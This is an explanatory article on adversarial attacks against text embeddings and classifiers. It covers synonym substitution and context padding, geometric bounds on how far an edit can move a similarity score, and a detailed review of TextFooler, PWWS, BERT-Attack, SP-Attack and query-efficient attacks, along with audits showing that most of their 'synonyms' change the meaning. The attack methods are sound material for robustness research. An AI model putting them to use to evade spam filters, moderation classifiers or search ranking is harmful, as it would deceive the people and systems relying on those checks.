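# Synonym substitution and context padding as attacks on text embeddings used for classification and search

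## How text becomes a vector, and how edits move it

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder calculates for a whole text. Developers train the encoder to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a question in different words, and companies use them to sort customer messages, filter posts and spot duplicates. In the simplest of these systems, the encoder processes the text once, and all later steps use only the embedding.

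People who write reviews, web pages or messages usually cannot change the encoder, but they control the text it processes. Synonym substitution replaces words with others intended to have the same meaning, in order to change a model's output. Context padding adds text before, after or around a passage without changing the passage itself. After either edit, the passage may still mean the same thing to a human reader, but its embedding will have moved. Whether that matters depends on how far the embedding moved, how much the score computed from it changed, and whether the resulting decision changed. A decision can stay the same after a large move in the embedding or change after a small one.

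### From words to one vector

An encoder first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The new movie is awesome" has five, not counting the special markers that many encoders add. Each token starts with its own vector, a list of numbers. Layers of attention then update each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "awesome" ends up with a somewhat different vector in a sentence about a film than in one about a responsibility.

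There are now five vectors, but the application needs one. Combining them is called pooling. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, mean pooling, which takes the average of the token vectors. In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the five token vectors might be (1, 0), (2, 1), (4, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 3). Their average, (2, 1), is the embedding.

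Now suppose a synonym for "awesome" has the vector (2, 2) and the other four tokens' vectors don't change. The average becomes (2, 0.8). The token's second number fell by 1, and the average's fell by a fifth as much. Under mean pooling, replacing one of n tokens changes the average by the change in that token's vector divided by n. A single swap in a long text therefore has little direct effect, but it can have an indirect one, because attention lets the new word change its neighbours' vectors too.

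Most systems compare two embeddings using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the usual definition, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (2, 1) and (2, 0.8) it is 0.997. Because it depends only on direction, applications commonly rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

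Real embeddings are longer, and their scores are less tidy. The *Semantic Textual Similarity* page in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, gives scores from a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 against "The new movie is so great" and 0.05 against "The dog plays in the garden". The sentences in the first pair mean nearly the same thing, but the encoder still places them a visible distance apart.

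Cosine scores are not comparable across encoders. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of online comments have an average cosine of 0.111 under the encoder mpnet, 0.520 under BGE and 0.924 under DeBERTa. A score of 0.9 can therefore indicate a near-paraphrase under one encoder and be ordinary for unrelated texts under another. Many encoders crowd their vectors around one direction, which is called anisotropy. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that anisotropy also makes longer texts look more alike when their token vectors are averaged.

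### Three ways to read a decision off an embedding

The simplest rule is a similarity threshold. A semantic cache, for instance, stores past chatbot questions with their answers and reuses an answer when a new question is similar enough to a stored one. The main tests of such caches in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Even without an attacker, 84.2% of the matches this rule accepted on 63,796 prompts from the chatbot comparison site LMArena were invalid by the benchmark's labels.

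The second is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and gives one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. *MTEB* (2022), a benchmark for comparing encoders, tests classification by embedding a labelled training set, fitting a logistic regression (a linear classifier that also turns the total into a probability), and scoring it on new texts. Its multilingual successor, *MMTEB* (2025), uses the same method.

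In dense retrieval, a search system embeds the user's query and every document, then ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart* page gives an example using Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an encoder that outputs 1,024 numbers per text. For the query "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?", a sentence about the reddish iron minerals of Mars scores 0.6115, one about Jupiter scores 0.4360, and one about photosynthesis scores 0.1893.

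Under each rule, a text's decision margin is the distance between its score and the threshold or rival score at which the decision changes. A stored question that scores 0.95 against a threshold of 0.90 has a margin of 0.05. The Jupiter sentence has to gain a little over 0.1755 to take first place, if the other two sentences stay as they are. For a linear classifier, the margin is the distance of the total from zero.

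### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The attacker controls only the text. Someone else controls the target model (the model whose output the attacker wants to change), its threshold and its stored documents. In the cache attacks that Zhang and colleagues study, for example, the attacker sends ordinary requests through the same interface as everyone else and cannot edit the storage.

Attackers' knowledge of the target model varies much more. An attacker who knows nothing about it can still substitute synonyms from a thesaurus or add filler, without knowing whether either will work. One who sees scores or rankings can try edits one at a time and keep those that help. Rankings can also be used to train a surrogate model. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends the search engine many queries, collects the ranked lists,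 and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. The attacker then edits a text until it fools the surrogate and submits it to the real engine. This works to the extent that texts that fool the surrogate also fool the real engine.

An attacker with the whole model, including its parameters, can use a faster method, described in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of word-level attacks. One backward pass through the model yields a gradient, which gives the direction in which moving each token's vector would change the output fastest. The attacker then ranks candidate replacements by how far each would move the vector in that direction. This ranking is approximate because it treats the model as roughly linear near the original text and each word as independent of the rest. Some attacks therefore use it only to make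 a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate.

The cache attackers have full access to the encoder but do not see the exact wording of the question a future user will ask.

An attacker tries to move a text either away from something or towards something. A spammer wants a message to land away from known spam, while a site owner wants a page to land closer to a popular query. Liu and colleagues use this difference to distinguish attacks on search, where the goal is to raise a document's rank, from attacks on classifiers, where the goal is to cause a wrong label. When there are only two labels, the aims coincide, because moving a text out of one label puts it in the other. Moving away is generally easier, because many directions lead away from a given point, while moving towards a query requires some idea of where the query is.

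The edited text must also remain usable, so synonym substitution has to preserve its meaning. Many attacks find replacements using word embeddings, vectors that each represent a single word, and assume that close neighbours are synonyms. Roth and colleagues point out that the neighbours also include opposites such as "east" and "west" or "fast" and "slow". A common safeguard is to compare the altered text with the original using a second encoder, called a reference encoder, and reject the altered text if their similarity falls below a threshold. This check has the same weaknesses as other similarity thresholds.

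The experiments often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts for which the attack changes the decision as intended. In ranking studies, any rise can count as a success, even from 900th place to 899th, so some studies also report the share of documents that reach the top ten or so. The second measure, nDCG@10, scores the quality of a search engine's first ten results from 0 to 100%, with higher scores when relevant documents are nearer the top.

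### Padding under mean pooling

The effect of padding has a simple formula if we assume that the encoder averages its token vectors and, for now, that added text doesn't change the original tokens' vectors. If the original text has n tokens with average vector a, and the added text has m tokens with average vector b, then the average over all the tokens is (na + mb) / (n + m). Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so we can drop the division by n + m.

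Assume further that a and b are equally long, with length 1 for convenience, and write c for the cosine between them. The dot product of na + mb with a is n + mc. The squared length of na + mb is n² + m² + 2nmc. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the similarity between the padded text and the original:

(n + mc) / √(n² + m² + 2nmc)

For an original of 50 tokens, this comes to:

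| Added tokens (m) | Dissimilar addition (c = 0.1) | Similar addition (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The padded embedding lies between a and b and moves towards b as m grows, so its similarity to a cannot fall below c, however much filler the attacker adds. Two hundred tokens of the similar addition lower the similarity about as much as fifty of the dissimilar one. If the addition points the same way as the original (c = 1), padding does not change the embedding's direction.

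Both values of c are realistic. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average distance between Wikipedia sentences under five encoders. Converted to cosines, the averages are about 0.10 for all-mpnet and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, 0.36 for bge-large, 0.71 for e5-large and 0.74 for gte-large. A value of 0.1 therefore fits unrelated filler under an encoder that places texts far apart. A value of 0.6 could be related filler under that same encoder, or filler on almost any subject under an encoder that places texts close together.

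So far this says only how far the text has moved from its former self, whereas a search engine or filter compares it with some other text q. If the original's similarity to q is t and the addition's is u, the same algebra gives the padded text a score of

(nt + mu) / √(n² + m² + 2nmc)

Suppose the original and the addition have 50 tokens each, with c = 0.1 and t = 0.6. The padding then moves the embedding by the same amount whatever q is, leaving it with a similarity of 0.74 to the original, but the effect on the score against q depends on u. The score falls from 0.6 to 0.40 if the addition is unrelated to q (u = 0), stays at 0.60 if u = 0.29, and rises to 0.94 if u = 0.8.

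The averaging picture fits real encoders reasonably well in broad terms, even though they read the padded text as a whole. Gao and colleagues proved a version of the formula for any number of equally weighted parts, showing that the more the parts differ from one another, the further the average lies from each of them. They then tested this on bge-large by joining ten sentences from scientific abstracts into one text, encoding it as a whole, and comparing the result with the embeddings of the separate sentences. Texts made of more varied sentences did lie further from their parts, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tried to rebuild document embeddings as weighted sums of sentence embeddings. The best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, which supports the idea of a sum, but not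 of one with equal weights.

The weights in fact depend on position, which the formula ignores. Lee and colleagues inserted "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text into reviews, essays and other documents, and grouped their encoders by the way each one keeps track of word order. Where the filler made up 20%, the average similarity to the original was as follows:

| Method of tracking word order | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
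|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Linear distance penalty (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

For an addition a fifth as long as the original, the formula gives 0.98 even with c = 0. That is about right for filler at the end, but it greatly underestimates the effect of filler at the start in two of the three groups. The paper suggests that training may be the cause, because the usual method cuts off the end of texts that are too long, so encoders are trained on more beginnings than endings.

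The formula also leaves out attention, which is probably its most serious omission for carefully chosen additions. New text changes the vectors of the tokens that were already there, so the term na is no longer exact. Hara and colleagues find that modern encoders draw the token vectors within one text close together in their attention-based layers. Padding can therefore change a text's token vectors before they are averaged.

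Some encoders do not average token vectors. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes pooling in general as a weighted sum of token vectors, of which the plain average is one case. Another case uses only the first token's vector and relies on attention to gather the rest of the text into it. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a paper on a compact encoder, compares the average with the first token, the last token and a learned weighting, and the average did best. But Zhang and colleagues used first-token pooling in all four of their encoders, and the padding formula applies to such systems at most by analogy.

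The assumption that a and b have equal length is easier to fix. With unequal lengths, n and m in the formula become n times the length of a and m times the length of b. An average of vectors that point in many directions is short, because they partly cancel, while an average of vectors that point the same way keeps its length. Fifty tokens of filler on one topic therefore shift the embedding more than fifty tokens of filler on mixed topics.

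### A limit on what any edit can do to a score

One result needs none of these assumptions. Let x be the embedding of the original text, x′ the embedding after an edit of any kind, and q whatever the system compares them with, all scaled to length 1. Write s for the cosine between x and x′. The score changes by the dot product of x′ − x with q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of q is 1, and the squared length of x′ − x is 1 + 1 − 2s. So no similarity score can change by more than

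√(2 − 2s)

The bound uses two standard results. Schubert derives the distance between unit vectors, and Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to prove a property of their cache defence. The bound holds for swaps and padding under any pooling method.

This limit is also looser than it may look. An edit that leaves the embedding at s = 0.98 can still change a score by up to 0.2. At s = 0.995 the limit is 0.1, and at s = 0.74, the case of fifty dissimilar tokens added to fifty, it is 0.72. An edit reaches the limit only if it moves the embedding directly towards or away from q. A random edit will seldom come close, but an attacker with access to scores or gradients searches for edits that do.

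When the old score t is known, Schubert has a tighter range. The angle between the text and q cannot change by more than the angle through which the edit turned the text, so the new score must lie between

st − √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)) and st + √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

For example, a text might score 0.95 where the threshold is 0.90. After an edit with s = 0.98, its score can be anywhere from 0.87 to 0.99, so the decision might flip. After an edit with s = 0.995, its score can't drop below 0.91, so the decision can't flip. The cruder bound can't rule out a flip in the second case, because it allows a change of 0.1 and the margin is 0.05.

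The same reasoning applies to rankings. For the Jupiter sentence to overtake the Mars sentence, an edit has to turn its embedding by at least the difference between the two sentences' angles to the query, which is about 12 degrees, or s = 0.979. A larger turn may or may not be enough, depending on its direction. For a linear classifier, an edit can change the total by at most √(2 − 2s) times the length of the weight vector.

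Zhang and colleagues give a small real example. A stored question, "what is the longest english word in the dictionary", has a similarity of 0.986 to another user's wording of it. With "Please tell me." in front, the similarity is 0.939. By the angle argument, those three words must have turned the embedding by more than 10 degrees. Both versions still clear the threshold of 0.90, so the cache returns the same answer. At a threshold of 0.95, the same edit would have prevented the match. The similarity between old and new text is therefore not enough to determine whether an attack worked, unless it is so high that no score could have crossed the threshold. In other cases, one also needs to know the direction of the movement and, above all, the text's original decision margin.

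## TextFooler, and an audit of whether its replacements are synonyms

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores can simply try edits one at a time and keep those that move the scores toward a wrong label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, a simple program that does this and became one of the most widely used word-swap attacks. It changes the classifier's label for most texts it tries, though some later attacks do better. TextFooler treats words with nearby embeddings as synonyms, but other researchers examined its replacements and found that few were synonyms of the original words.

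### How TextFooler picks its words

TextFooler works from outside the classifier. It sends in texts, gets back labels with confidence scores, and uses nothing else about the model.

TextFooler first measures how much each word affects the classifier's output. It deletes each word in turn, leaving the others in place, and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is negative, and 60% confident once the word "contrived" is deleted, the importance of "contrived" is 0.30. If a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. A deletion that took "negative" from 0.90 to 0.45 and "positive" from 0.10 to 0.55 would score 0.90. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" and sorts the rest by importance.

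TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements, which are the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings. In ordinary word embeddings, these neighbours include opposites, as Roth and colleagues warned. TextFooler therefore uses a "counter-fitted" set, whose makers adjusted the vectors to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

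A candidate is then kept only if it is the same part of speech as the original word and leaves the text similar enough to the original. A reference encoder, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google researchers released in 2018, measures that similarity.

Finally, TextFooler tries the surviving candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word, continuing until the label changes or no words are left.

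One review in the paper describes characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

### What it did to the classifiers of 2020

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier. Two were older designs, a convolutional network (WordCNN) and a recurrent one (WordLSTM), both built on fixed word embeddings. The third was BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, with a classification layer on top. Developers train the encoder and the layer together, so that the embeddings separate the labels. On 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, BERT did as follows:

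| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Similarity to original (USE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| IMDb film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |

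On the short movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on 86.6% of the texts BERT had labelled correctly. It changed about three words per review. The older classifiers did worse, and WordCNN's accuracy on IMDb fell from 89.2% to zero with 3.5% of the words changed. The similarities in the last column come from the reference encoder, so they don't measure how far BERT's own embedding of each text moved.

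Most of the drop in accuracy depended on choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on the movie reviews and 80.8% on AG News. This fits the geometry described in the previous section, where an edit of a given size barely changes a score unless it moves the embedding in a particular direction.

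Texts altered to fool one model often did not fool another. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDb reviews that had fooled WordCNN, and WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of those that had fooled BERT. The attack carried over better on SNLI, a dataset where the classifier decides whether one short sentence follows from another. Accuracy there was between 49% and 68% on texts made to fool a different model.

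Human judges rated TextFooler's altered texts favorably. Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge each of 100 altered movie reviews and 100 altered SNLI sentences. The judges rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. Their labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on the reviews and 85% on SNLI. They also marked each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

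TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter, which is meant to preserve meaning, stopped few attacks. Without it, BERT's accuracy under attack would have been 6.2% instead of 11.5% on the movie reviews, and 11.2% instead of 13.6% on IMDb.

### Other places to find candidates

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) lists three sources of replacement words: word embeddings, WordNet and masked language models. WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its candidates from WordNet and does not check their meaning any further.

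A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it. BERT was first trained this way, and two attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack and BAE, use its predictions as candidate replacements. These are meant to read naturally, but they may not keep the original word's meaning. For example, both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "the film was ___".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran all four attacks on the same BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each dataset:

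| Attack | Source of candidates | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word embeddings | 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | None | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 0.2 | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BERT-Attack and BAE get their replacement words from the same kind of source, but their success rates differ widely, which Hauser and colleagues link to BAE's much higher similarity threshold. A high success rate can therefore result from a clever search or from lenient rules about what counts as a synonym, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

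### One changed word can be enough

Many of these attacks needed only one swap. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured the share of successful attacks on BERT that changed a single word. For TextFooler, it was 17.0% on AG News and 49.2% on the short movie reviews. For CLARE, an attack based on a masked language model, it was 38.6% and 66.2%.

They then measured how often each word in BERT's vocabulary could flip a label by replacing a single word anywhere in a text. Testing every combination took 197 hours of processor time on AG News and 115 on the movie reviews. On AG News, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1% could each flip at least 38.7%. On the movie reviews, the corresponding figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. These counts ignore meaning and fluency, so they measure how close the texts lie to the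 decision boundary, not how many good attacks exist.

SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built on this, tries the 50 most powerful words at every position in a text. It keeps results with a USE similarity above 0.8 and favors fluent ones. By changing one word, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of movie reviews. Finding the 50 words efficiently requires the classifier's gradients, but someone with inside access could pass the list to others, who would need only the ordinary interface.

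SP-Attack picks replacements for their power over the classifier and checks similarity afterwards, so it is not really a synonym attack. According to the paper, the word "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology. Presumably the word was common in the technology articles BERT was trained on, so BERT gave it too much weight. Human judges still rated SP-Attack's texts no worse than those from the other attacks. They said that 87% of the altered AG News texts and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label, against 80% and 69% for TextFooler.

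### Where success rates stand

By 2025, attacks on BERT sentiment classifiers had almost no room left to improve their success rates, and researchers competed on the number of queries instead. Queries matter because a service can notice an account that sends hundreds of near-identical texts. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compared attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDb reviews:

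| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhos and colleagues' attack | 99.7% | 27 | 5.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 | 14.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 99.6% | 787 | 4.2% |
| PWWS | 97.4% | 1,439 | 7.4% |
| BAE | 55.3% | 805 | 3.0% |

Their attack saves queries by doing most of the search for swaps in advance. Using a modified TextFooler, they attacked many reviews containing the 200 most common content words and recorded which swaps helped change the label. They scored a swap higher the more it affected the classifier and the more often it had worked, and lower the more it reduced sentence similarity. This produced two lists that hardly overlap, one for changing the label from positive to negative and one for the reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps make a positive review look negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" does not necessarily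 help make a negative review look positive, partly because "brainy" is rare in reviews.

When attacking a new review, the program applies the best-scoring swaps from the relevant list until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. The 27 queries do not include those used in preparation. Preparing on a different but similar model worked nearly as well, with a success rate of up to 99.3% and about 30 queries, so the target's owner might never see the preparatory attacks. Some of the success may be because the classifier was easy to fool, since Enhos and colleagues had trained it on only 1,000 reviews.

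Five English teachers read 100 of the altered reviews and on average gave 95.6 of them the original label. They rated the reviews' similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and called the writing "clunky" and "unnatural".

A genetic algorithm can make an attack succeed more often, but with more changes to the text. It keeps a population of altered texts, combines the best ones and repeats. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), one such attack changed 21.4% of the words and cut a WordCNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE changed 12.9% and cut it to 27.6%.

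Attacks in other languages have done less damage. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. No counter-fitted embeddings exist for Ukrainian, and in ordinary embeddings the neighbours of "good" included "not good" and "bad", so they gave TextFooler a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries and software that puts each replacement into the right grammatical form. They tested three encoders on product reviews, news headlines and social media posts. The most damaging single swap from the dictionary lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.6 percentage points. The full TextFooler attack lowered it by 10.6 to 40.3 points, and BERT-Attack by 10.6 to 27.0.

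They also gave some of the successful attack texts to GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model from 2024. Its accuracy was 15 points lower on the product reviews that TextFooler had altered than on the originals, and 0.8 points lower on the altered headlines. This tests only whether the attacks transfer, because nobody searched for swaps that would fool GPT-4o. Its accuracy on the original reviews was also just 44%, so there is some doubt about how much of the drop the swaps caused.

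Mudryi and Ignatenko read 900 of the altered texts and accepted between 23% and 51% of the replacements, depending on the attack and the dataset. Most of the rejected ones changed the meaning. In one headline, TextFooler replaced the "teams" of Formula 1 with "commands", because the Ukrainian word for "team" can also mean an order. BERT-Attack changed "very nice cookie" to "very nice milk".

### What an altered text has to preserve

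Counting the genuine successes requires a standard for the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four requirements besides fooling the model: the text should keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original wording, and not look tampered with. Its examples alter a line from Shakespeare. Comparing thee to "a winter's day" changes the meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious even though the sense is intact.

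Not every attacker has to meet all four. People who download an illegal copy of a document may not mind odd wording, because they want the document. A replacement can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. For example, a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English should change its answer when "wherefore" replaces "why".

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes between two passages preserved the meaning. They required an average of 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Half of the altered texts had more errors than their originals, according to a grammar checker. Judges could tell real movie reviews from altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

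These results are much worse than the similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 that Jin and colleagues reported, probably largely because the question was worded differently. Two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even when one of the changed words reverses the point. Hauser and colleagues make the same argument and add that judges may not bother to look for a few changed words in a long text. They highlighted the changes for their own judges.

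### Checking the replacements against a dictionary

Human ratings show that the replacements are poor, but not what is wrong with them. To find the cause, Chiang and Lee (2022) sorted the replacements by type in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*.

The audit began with PWWS, which should do best because it takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of synonyms. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them all. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS may use any of the three.

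Chiang and Lee took 4,140 AG News texts with which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier. They used software to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were, and 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different verb tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. In one text, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood. The figures are approximate because the software makes mistakes, and an appendix to the paper puts the share that matched the original sense at 16.2%.

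The other sources of replacement words did worse. For words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each source and counted how many were of each type. "Hidden word" means that BERT predicted the candidates without seeing the original word, and "visible word" means that it could see the original.

| Type of candidate (average number out of 30) | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, hidden word | BERT, visible word |
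|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the matching sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even the best of the three offered a matching synonym for only about one word in five. Of the swaps TextFooler actually made against BERT on AG News, 0.8% were synonyms in the matching sense and 90.9% fell into none of the categories. In one sample, TextFooler changed arthritis patients in Singapore to bursitis patients in Malaysia.

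But WordNet does not list every near-synonym, and any it omits count as "none of these". Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words in that group. Hauser and colleagues' ratings help fill this gap. They showed people 100 swaps from each attack, with a few words of context, and asked whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The share of swaps that scored above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

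People accepted about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps, far more than passed the WordNet check. They also preferred TextFooler to PWWS, while PWWS did much better on the WordNet check, which favours it because PWWS chooses its replacements from WordNet. By either measure, roughly three-quarters or more of the swaps fail.

Each additional swap makes an altered text less likely to be valid. If 24% of swaps are acceptable and a text is valid only when all its swaps are, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps about 6%, and one with three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues did this calculation using the actual number of swaps in each text and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes, and around 1% of BAE's, preserved the meaning throughout. The calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues think this makes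 the estimates too generous, because the more changes a text contains, the less willing readers are to say that it means the same.

### Why the similarity checks miss bad swaps

Poor candidates matter only if they pass TextFooler's filters. The first filter measures the similarity between the embeddings of the original word and the candidate. Chiang and Lee tested whether a threshold on this similarity could separate synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from other words, using a measure on which a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5. It scored 0.98 against opposites and at least 0.90 against random words, so counter-fitting had worked as intended. But it scored only 0.627 against synonyms of the wrong sense, because a word embedding gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the similarity cannot reflect which sense is meant. Against other forms of the same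 word it scored 0.433, worse than random, so a stricter threshold tends to keep "recommends" and reject "commend".

The sentence encoder takes the context as input, so in principle it could detect a synonym of the wrong sense. To test this, Chiang and Lee took the AG News texts and the positions where TextFooler had swapped words. They replaced between 1 and 10 of these words with words of a single type, such as matching synonyms, synonyms of another sense, antonyms or random frequent words. After each replacement, they used USE to compare the new text with the original, looking only at the changed word and seven words on either side, as TextFooler does.

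Similarity fell as more words were changed, but the type of replacement made little difference. Texts with opposites scored almost the same as texts with synonyms, and synonyms with the right sense scored no higher than those with the wrong sense. Even when the replacements were random frequent words, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. Many attacks use thresholds of about 0.85 or lower, which would let through many of these texts. Similarities were even higher when Chiang and Lee compared whole texts instead of the 15-word windows.

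Of the newer encoders, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 gave much the same pattern as USE, and all-mpnet-base-v2, then the best encoder in the Sentence Transformers library, also could not separate good swaps from bad ones. A smaller model trained to rate the similarity of sentence pairs was better at detecting opposites, but it still could not distinguish the right sense of a word from the wrong one.

Mean pooling makes this less surprising, because a single swap has little direct effect on an average over many words. Jin and colleagues had found that, across their classification tests, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in sentence similarity. They took this as a sign that both were good measures of how much a text had changed. Chiang and Lee's test makes it seem more likely that the similarity score largely reflected how many words had changed.

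This matters for anyone who uses the similarity between two embeddings as evidence that an edit was harmless. A score of 0.9 between the original and altered texts may reflect preserved meaning, or just that most of the words are unchanged.

### What stricter rules leave

Morris and colleagues tried to repair TextFooler by tightening its filters. Their thresholds came from human ratings, and were the levels at which people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The minimum similarity between word embeddings rose from 0.5 to 0.90 (Jin and colleagues' paper gives the original setting as 0.7), and the minimum sentence similarity rose to 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. People now rated the preservation of meaning at around 4 out of 5, and could pick out altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. The success rate against BERT collapsed:

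| Dataset | Original TextFooler | With strict filters |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (the same task as SNLI, with more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in attack success came from the word-level threshold. Removing it while keeping the other two filters brought success on IMDb back up to 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler. Those two filters stopped almost nothing there, even though one required a seemingly strict sentence similarity of 0.98 and the other checked grammar.

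Even the old word-level threshold of 0.5 made attacks that had no such threshold much less successful. When Hauser and colleagues added it, success on AG News fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack, and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE.

TextFooler also accepted worse synonyms than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which explains why Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for it. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both search methods, the genetic algorithm did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under TextFooler's rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

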